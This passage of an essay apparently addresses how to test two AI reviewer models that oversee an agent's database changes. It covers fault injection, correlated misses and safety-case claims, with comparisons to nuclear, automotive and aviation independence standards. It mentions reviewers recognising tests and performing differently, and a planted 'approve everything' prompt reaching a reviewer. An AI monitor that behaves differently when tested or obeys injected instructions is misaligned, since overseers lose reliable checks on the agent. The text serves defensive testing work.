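| Formatting program | The end of the request, with the deletion, is missing | Both reviewers report an incomplete request | Text each reviewer received; who noticed, and when; whether anyone blocked it | Both reviewers approve what is left |
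| Password vault | Neither reviewer can get its key | Nothing runs, and the engineer gets an alert | Time until the alert; whether the change stayed on hold | Both reviewers stop answering |
| Release system | A prompt that says "approve everything" enters the release queue | The prompt reaches one reviewer, fails a check and goes no further | Who stopped the release, and when; whether the other reviewer blocked the deletion | Both reviewers receive the prompt |
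| Company network gateway | All traffic slows down by 30 seconds during a harmless job | The engineer's stop command takes another route | Who noticed, and when; time from the command until the job actually stopped | The feeds and the stop command are both late |
| Staff table in the live database | The console can't read it during a harmless job | The engineer logs in from the console's own list | Who noticed, and when; time to log in; whether the job stopped | The engineer can't log in |

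Some results in the last column are more dangerous than others. Losing the vault only delays changes, but a stalled collector can cause the company to lose its orders table.

A single joint miss might be a coincidence, so testers should also submit similar deletions while the collector is working. If the reviewers jointly miss 5% of those, the chance that they would miss three in a row during the fault, if the fault had no effect, is about one in 8,000. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it covers only the fault that the testers tried. Reviewers that notice a 20-minute freeze may overlook a two-minute one.

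The last two tests need a running job, because the engineer can't stop a deletion that never starts. Testers could use the agent's account to copy rows slowly into an empty table, then count how many rows arrive after the engineer presses stop. This tests the whole path from the console to the database.

Cloudflare found a similar weakness in its emergency access. Its engineers reached internal systems through the company's own security products, so an outage of the whole network could have locked them out when they needed to repair it. The company built backup authorization for 18 key services, then had more than 200 people practice emergency procedures on 7 April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026).

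### Finding out why both reviewers missed it

If both reviewers approve a planted deletion, they may have read the same bad data, or one may have followed the other. Two further experiments can separate these causes.

The first test is to hide Reviewer A's verdict from Reviewer B. A status line in the change request could reveal A's approval even if the company may believe the verdict is already hidden. Testers can choose half of the planted faulty changes at random, add a note that A approved them, and remove every trace of A's verdict from the rest. If B misses more of the changes with the note, B is relying on A.

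The second test is to give Reviewer B evidence from a different source, such as the database's own list of active transactions, for a random half of the changes. If this makes B block deletions it would otherwise have approved, the shared data caused at least some of the joint misses.

Testers can combine the two experiments. Suppose they plant 200 deletions, 50 for each combination, and show both reviewers readings from a stalled collector except where B gets the transaction list. The numbers of deletions that B misses might be:

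| | B reads Feed 2 | B reads the transaction list |
|---|---|---|
| B sees "approved by A" | 48 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| B sees no verdict | 47 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

As long as B reads Feed 2, hiding A's verdict makes almost no difference, because the stalled collector misleads B anyway. Giving B a separate source removes most of the misses. The gap between 12 and 5 suggests that B also relies somewhat on A's approval, but with only 50 deletions in each group, it could be due to chance. The company should change B's data source before it considers hiding A's verdicts.

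The five remaining misses may be B's own mistakes, or they may come from something else the reviewers share, such as the policy document. If A also misses those five when it has good data, a shared cause becomes more likely.

The engineer could take part in the same kind of experiment and see the reviewers' verdicts for only half of the planted changes. Engineers should know in advance that the company runs such tests, but not when.

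### Limits on harm

Tests on live systems can cause the failures they are meant to prevent. Krishnan acknowledges that Google's DiRT exercises have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. They also occupy hundreds of staff for several days. Experts from several teams review each test beforehand, and every test needs a plan for undoing it. Staff in a command center monitor all the tests and can reverse them.

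Google also exempts services that it already knows would fail a test, since it would learn nothing new from an outage. It counts these services as having failed, and a service can pass only by taking the test. The company could treat its two feeds the same way. If the map already shows that both get their readings from one collector, the company can record a failure and give Feed 2 its own collector before testing.

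Facebook moved traffic in stages and stopped if measurements of a service's health got worse. The first step was small because some outages start with a malformed request, and moving that request elsewhere spreads the outage. In August 2023, a single flight plan shut down the UK air traffic control system that processes flight plans, then shut down its backup when the backup tried to process the same plan.

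While the collector is frozen, Reviewers A and B would also judge the agent's real changes on stale data. The company should either hold those changes until the test ends or send the frozen readings only with planted changes. The second option is safer for long experiments like the one with 200 deletions, but it doesn't test whether both feeds stop when the collector does. A short freeze of the collector at a quiet hour can test that. A timer should end the freeze even if the testers lose access to the collector.

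A real emergency may happen during a test, and staff who know about the test may dismiss the alarm. One person should therefore hold the list of planted changes and check every alarm against it, while everyone else treats each alarm as real.

### Reviewers who recognize the test

People perform better when they know that someone is testing them. *Aviation Security* (2016), by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) covert tests of passenger screeners at US airports. Local TSA staff usually organized the tests. When the TSA hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in the earlier local tests.

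TSA officials already suspected that screeners recognized the local tests. Some airports struggled to find testers their screeners didn't know, and one smaller airport used new hires, National Guard members and federal agents. The gap narrowed during another six months of contractor testing, and officials attributed this to better communication with the people who ran the local tests.

A reviewer model might recognize a test from clues, such as planted changes that arrive on the hour or never refer to a support ticket. The company can check for such clues by giving a person or another model a mixture of planted and real changes and asking which are which. If that person or model does much better than chance, the reviewers might too. Hiding the clues removes the most obvious ways to recognize a test, but it doesn't prove that a reviewer can't recognize one.

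Planted errors can also make reviewers more alert, because people are more likely to overlook things that rarely appear. This is one reason for showing screeners planted threats. If an engineer normally sees 40 harmful changes a year and the company plants another 200, the measured error rate may apply only while the planting continues. A model that starts each review afresh wouldn't become more alert in this way.

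### Planted errors that are too easy

At the European airport, screeners found the item in 79% of covert tests but detected a larger share of planted images. Buser and colleagues suggest that some planted images may look artificial. Detection rates also rose over the four years, but the data couldn't show whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images.

Easy tests distort joint failure rates much more than individual ones. Suppose 10% of real harmful changes are hard, and each reviewer misses half of those and 2% of the rest, with no other link between their errors. The company then plants only easy changes:

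| | Planted changes | Real harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer misses | 2% | 6.8% |
| Both reviewers miss | 0.04% | 2.5% |

The test underestimates each reviewer's miss rate by a factor of about three and their joint miss rate by about 60. The reviewers look perfectly independent in the test because it leaves out the hard changes that they fail on together.

The company can make its tests harder by planting disguised versions of real changes that both reviewers missed. A test of only these changes would exaggerate the joint failure rate, so the company should report results for hard and ordinary changes separately. It also has to replace planted changes that have become familiar. The TSA replaced images that nearly everyone detected, and reassessed those that screeners often missed to check whether they were unrealistically difficult. Removing every difficult case would make the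 test useless, so someone should check why reviewers miss a planted change before discarding it.

### When to repeat the tests

Results apply to the system that the company tested. A regular schedule can reveal faults that develop unnoticed, but some changes call for new tests immediately:

| What changed | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A reviewer's model or prompt | Planted changes sent to both reviewers, with and without the other's verdict |
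| A supplier, or the cloud that hosts its model | Loss of that supplier or cloud at full load |
| A feed, the collector or the formatting program | Frozen, false and incomplete data |
| The network, the console or its login system | Stopping a harmless job while the usual route or login is unavailable |

Testing can lapse when a change makes it most necessary. GAO found that the TSA had switched off threat image projection on some new X-ray machines for long periods because the software was incompatible. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results.

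When a reviewer's maker releases a new version, the company can run the old and new versions on the same planted changes. This is more sensitive than comparing results on different changes, because differences in difficulty cancel out. The company should also check which changes the new version misses. If it misses fewer overall but more of those the other reviewer also misses, the pair may have become worse.

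A maker may also update its model without telling customers. To detect this, the company could plant five faulty changes a day. If Reviewer B normally misses 8% of them, it would approve all five on about three days in a million. If an update made B approve everything, one day's results would therefore be enough to show it. If the update only doubled B's miss rate to 16%, the company would need about 90 planted changes, or 18 days, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

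Dependencies can return after engineers have removed them. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta. The program that starts and stops other software in a data center kept its records in a storage service that was supposed to be controlled separately, but the program had mistakenly come to manage that service itself. A faulty update made the program shut down software, including the storage service, which disabled the program too. Engineers couldn't undo the update in the usual way.

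Because Meta had installed the update in only one data center, it could move users elsewhere. It then repaired the program with a recovery tool it had built and tested for such emergencies. Automatic checks kept the tool working, but engineers rarely used it, so Meta introduced mandatory drills. Staff changes can therefore also be a reason to repeat a drill. Data center employees told Prince that the only technician on the night shift during Cloudflare's 2023 outage had been in the job for a week.

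## How much independence standards and safety arguments accept

Even with tests and logs, someone must decide when engineers can take credit for a second channel. Taking credit means relying on the channel in the safety calculation, for instance by multiplying its failure rate by another channel's. The nuclear, car and aircraft industries differ considerably in what a company must show before taking credit.

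### Nuclear plants: assume the shared failure

Digital protection systems in nuclear plants often run identical software in their redundant parts, so one bug could disable them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a policy on this since 1993, and *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) gives the current version. An applicant to install such a system must look for faults that could defeat several parts at once. For each fault, the applicant must show that the design prevents the failure or limits its effects, or that the failure adds little to the plant's risk. The applicant may rely on a different kind of backup, but must document why the same fault is unlikely to defeat it. The backup can be automatic or manual, but it must be good enough to work in the emergency and must act in time.

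NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) explains what the agency's staff accept as evidence. Each part has to be able to do the safety job alone. The parts can't share a power supply, memory or communication link whose failure would stop the job, or a maintenance tool whose failure could affect them all. The plant must also check periodically that each part still works. The two database reviewers would probably not meet the maintenance tool requirement, because one release system installs both prompts.

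An applicant can instead rule out a shared bug by testing, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. At a million tests a second, trying every combination of 32 on-off inputs takes 72 minutes, and 64 inputs take about 585,000 years, without testing any sequences. Only very simple devices can pass this way, and nobody could try every text that a reviewer model might receive.

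For a manual backup, the applicant must show through a human factors evaluation that operators can do the job reliably in the time available. The controls should connect downstream of any equipment that the shared fault could affect, so a stop command from the engineer's console should reach the database without passing through the company gateway. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *SECY-22-0076* (2022) calls for manual backups that don't depend on software, though the Commission doesn't require them to be hardwired.

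An applicant can test whether a shared failure matters by assuming that it happens, with a probability of 1, and calculating how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. If the increase is below one in a million per year, and the increase in large early releases of radiation is below one in ten million per year, the staff accept ordinary design and checking. Suppose an event that needs the protection system occurs once in 100 years, and the plant's other defenses then fail one time in 1,000. If the protection system is certain to fail, the core is damaged once in 100,000 years, which is ten times the limit. The applicant then has to justify other protective measures or provide a different kind of backup.

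The database company could likewise assume that both reviewers approve all 40 harmful changes in a year, then work out what damage remains. It may not need to know the error correlation if it can restore any lost table within minutes, but it does need to know it if losing a table means losing orders.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to this assumption. It argued that a probability of 1, on top of other pessimistic assumptions such as those about fires, could distort the results, and it wanted applicants to be allowed to use justified best estimates. In NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff answered that experience with digital systems was too limited to support such estimates, but they allowed a cautious figure below 1 if the applicant can defend it. For the most safety-significant systems, however, Dorman (2022),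 in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, had already said that the staff would not approve a calculation that lowers the probability of the shared failure on the basis of good design techniques.

I find the staff's position reasonable on the evidence they had, but caution has a cost too.

Thomas and Scarola (2018), in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, called qualifying digital equipment "a major impediment" to dealing with obsolete analog controls. A strict rule about new equipment can therefore keep old equipment in service. Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, still describe shared failures and reliability estimates as challenges, though more data may eventually settle the argument.

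In its guidance, the NRC mentions a published method for scoring how diverse a system is, but warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that an applicant can't use it as the only justification. The same caution should apply to scores for how differently two language models write.

NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes an explicit requirement that designers of safety systems address common-cause failures. A separate proposal would let applicants depart from the NRC's General Design Criteria by justifying the departure in the application instead of seeking an exemption. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supports the added flexibility but warns that it could introduce new vulnerabilities. The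 committee also questions a draft guide under which compliance with the existing rules would by itself prove that a design has adequate layers of defense. Compliance is adequate proof for the large water-cooled reactors for which the NRC wrote the rules, but it isn't evident that the same is true for new designs.

### Cars: split the requirement

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, lets carmakers develop redundant elements less rigorously if those elements are independent. The standard has four integrity levels, from A to D, and D demands the most rigorous development. Engineers may split a level D requirement between two independent elements if each could meet the safety goal alone. They can then develop both to level B, one to C and the other to A, or one to D and the other under ordinary quality management.

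The split is valid only if the elements are sufficiently independent. Engineers must carry out a dependent failure analysis, which looks for shared causes of failure and for ways that one element's failure could make the other fail. They examine possible causes such as shared power supplies, common inputs, identical components and heat, and must address any plausible cause they find. Without adequate independence, both elements keep the original level D. The standard's default is therefore that each element must be good enough by itself, whereas the NRC's test starts from the assumption that all the redundant parts fail.

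The evidence for independence is mostly an engineering judgment about the design, not a measured joint failure rate. But Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that two teams will find the same inputs hard even if their programs share no parts, which an analysis of power supplies and wiring won't reveal. Two copies of one program contain the same bugs, so using them can't justify splitting a safety requirement between them.

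ASIL levels describe how rigorously engineers develop something, not how often it fails, so adding them, as if B plus B made D, doesn't give a failure rate. Splitting a requirement doesn't relax the targets for random hardware failures either. In *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), Joseph D'Ambrosio and Rami Debouk of General Motors, who had helped develop the standard, warned that companies didn't always use the method as intended.

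### Aircraft: build each program as if it were alone

Under DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, developers may use several dissimilar programs. But *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) explains that there is usually no way to measure how much protection the differences give. Developers therefore normally treat dissimilarity as an addition to the usual work, not as a substitute for any of it.

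Airbus followed this approach on the A320. The aircraft has two types of flight control computer, each with a control program and a monitoring program, for four programs in all. Airbus developed them to the strictest standard of the time and took no credit for their differences. The hardware differences helped at least once, when the air conditioning failed on an aircraft whose computers of one type contained parts that couldn't tolerate the heat. Both computers of that type stopped, and those of the other type took over.

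On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei, disabling the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights with no other known failure of this type. Even with no failures at all, that many flights would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 2.9 million flights.

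A US military handbook calls for a common-mode failure probability of one in a billion in some flight systems. Engineers check this with fault trees and hazard analysis, which can find shared causes of failure but can't confirm that figure. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that designers can't rely on diverse software for protection. They recommend combining it with other measures, such as checking inputs, isolating programs from each other and adding a timer that restarts an unresponsive computer. They rate how well each measure works against different failures, but acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

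Aviation does give some credit for independence at the level of whole systems. Under ARP4754A, an industry guideline, a function whose errors could cause a catastrophe normally needs development level A, the highest. If the catastrophe would require errors in two independent functions, engineers may develop both to level B, or one to A and the other to C. They must support the claim of independence with evidence, including the searches for common causes that aircraft engineers already carry out. Unlike carmakers, they can't develop the second function under ordinary quality management alone.

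### AI: layers without a test of independence

Under the EU's AI Act, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone using the system acts on it. Such a system might pick a person out of a crowd by their face. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. It also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

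The word "separately" in the Act could require less than it seems to. The preamble allows the two people to work for the same organization, and one may be the person operating the system. It also suggests that automatic logs of the two verifications could be enough. Such a log can record both names and times without recording whether the second person knew the first one's answer. The Sydney hospital had a detailed policy on independent checks, but only 1% of the doses that needed an independent check received one.

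The Act scheduled this rule to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones it to 2 December 2027.

Providers of high-risk AI systems must also make them as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The Act says they may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans, but it sets no specific test for whether the backup fails independently. A provider could therefore cite a second server running the same model, which would help if the first server broke but not if the model misread the input.

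Developers' own rules also rely on layers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes layered security controls for networks, devices and staff, and outside assessments of whether they work. OpenAI also tests the safeguards that limit misuse of its models. Before accepting a model's remaining risks, it documents why they are acceptable and names foreseeable conditions that could invalidate this justification. Such conditions are useful, and many safety documents lack them.

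The framework's rules for assessing and reducing risk don't require evidence that one safeguard works when another fails, and testing each safeguard separately wouldn't provide it. OpenAI is more cautious about what its models can do, since it may treat a model as having reached a dangerous capability threshold if it can't rule that out. It could apply the same caution to safeguards by counting two as one until someone shows that they fail on different attacks.

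Outside assessors could ask for that evidence, though they may depend on the company for pay and access. If several companies hire the same firm, its blind spots could also become a shared cause of failure.

### Writing the argument down

A safety argument, often called a safety case, is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim that evidence could contradict. The database company could claim that its two reviewers together miss at most 9% of harmful changes, which is the upper end of the 95% interval for their joint failure rate. This is a better claim than "the reviewers are independent", which the company's log of 200 harmful changes refutes.

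Reviewer A missed 20 of the 200 changes, so the same method gives an upper limit of 15% for A alone. Adding Reviewer B lowers the limit that the company can defend from 15% to 9%. Multiplying the two miss rates would have given a joint miss rate of 0.8%. If the company has since given Feed 2 its own collector, the true joint rate is probably lower, but the company can't tell from the old log how much lower.

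The company then needs evidence for each of the three conditions, along with an honest account of what could still be wrong:

| Condition | Evidence for Reviewer B | Doubt left | Event that withdraws the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B doesn't fail for the same reason as A | Both verdicts on every known harmful change; a test in which A's collector freezes and B still blocks a deletion | Both reviewers follow one policy document | Someone changes a model, prompt or feed, or finds an unlisted shared cause |
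| People can trust B's verdict | Planted requests that tell reviewers to approve; a check of who can edit Feed 2 | Attackers may try something that the testers didn't | B obeys a planted instruction, or starts reading a feed that any employee can edit |
| B acts in time | A test at full load; a trial showing that no change runs without B's approval | A longer emergency could create a larger backlog | Someone allows changes to run when B's review times out |

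The company should choose these events before they happen, because a manager with a deadline will easily find reasons why a new prompt doesn't matter. Once one occurs, the company assumes that B catches nothing A misses and returns to the 15% figure. If 15% is too high, it can hold all deletions, or have the engineer read each full command, until new tests justify relying on B again.

The company could also set a limit on the number of joint misses. If the true joint rate were 9%, eight or more joint misses among the next 40 harmful changes would occur only about 2.4% of the time, so eight would be good grounds for withdrawing the claim. But by then eight harmful changes would have got through. The company should therefore investigate every joint miss and suspend the credit as soon as one appears to have a shared cause that the argument left out.

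People who write a safety argument usually want it to succeed, which can make them poor judges of it. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people working on the safety case had been careless, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The database company could ask someone outside the project to look for a fault that defeats both reviewers, and give that person enough access to test it.
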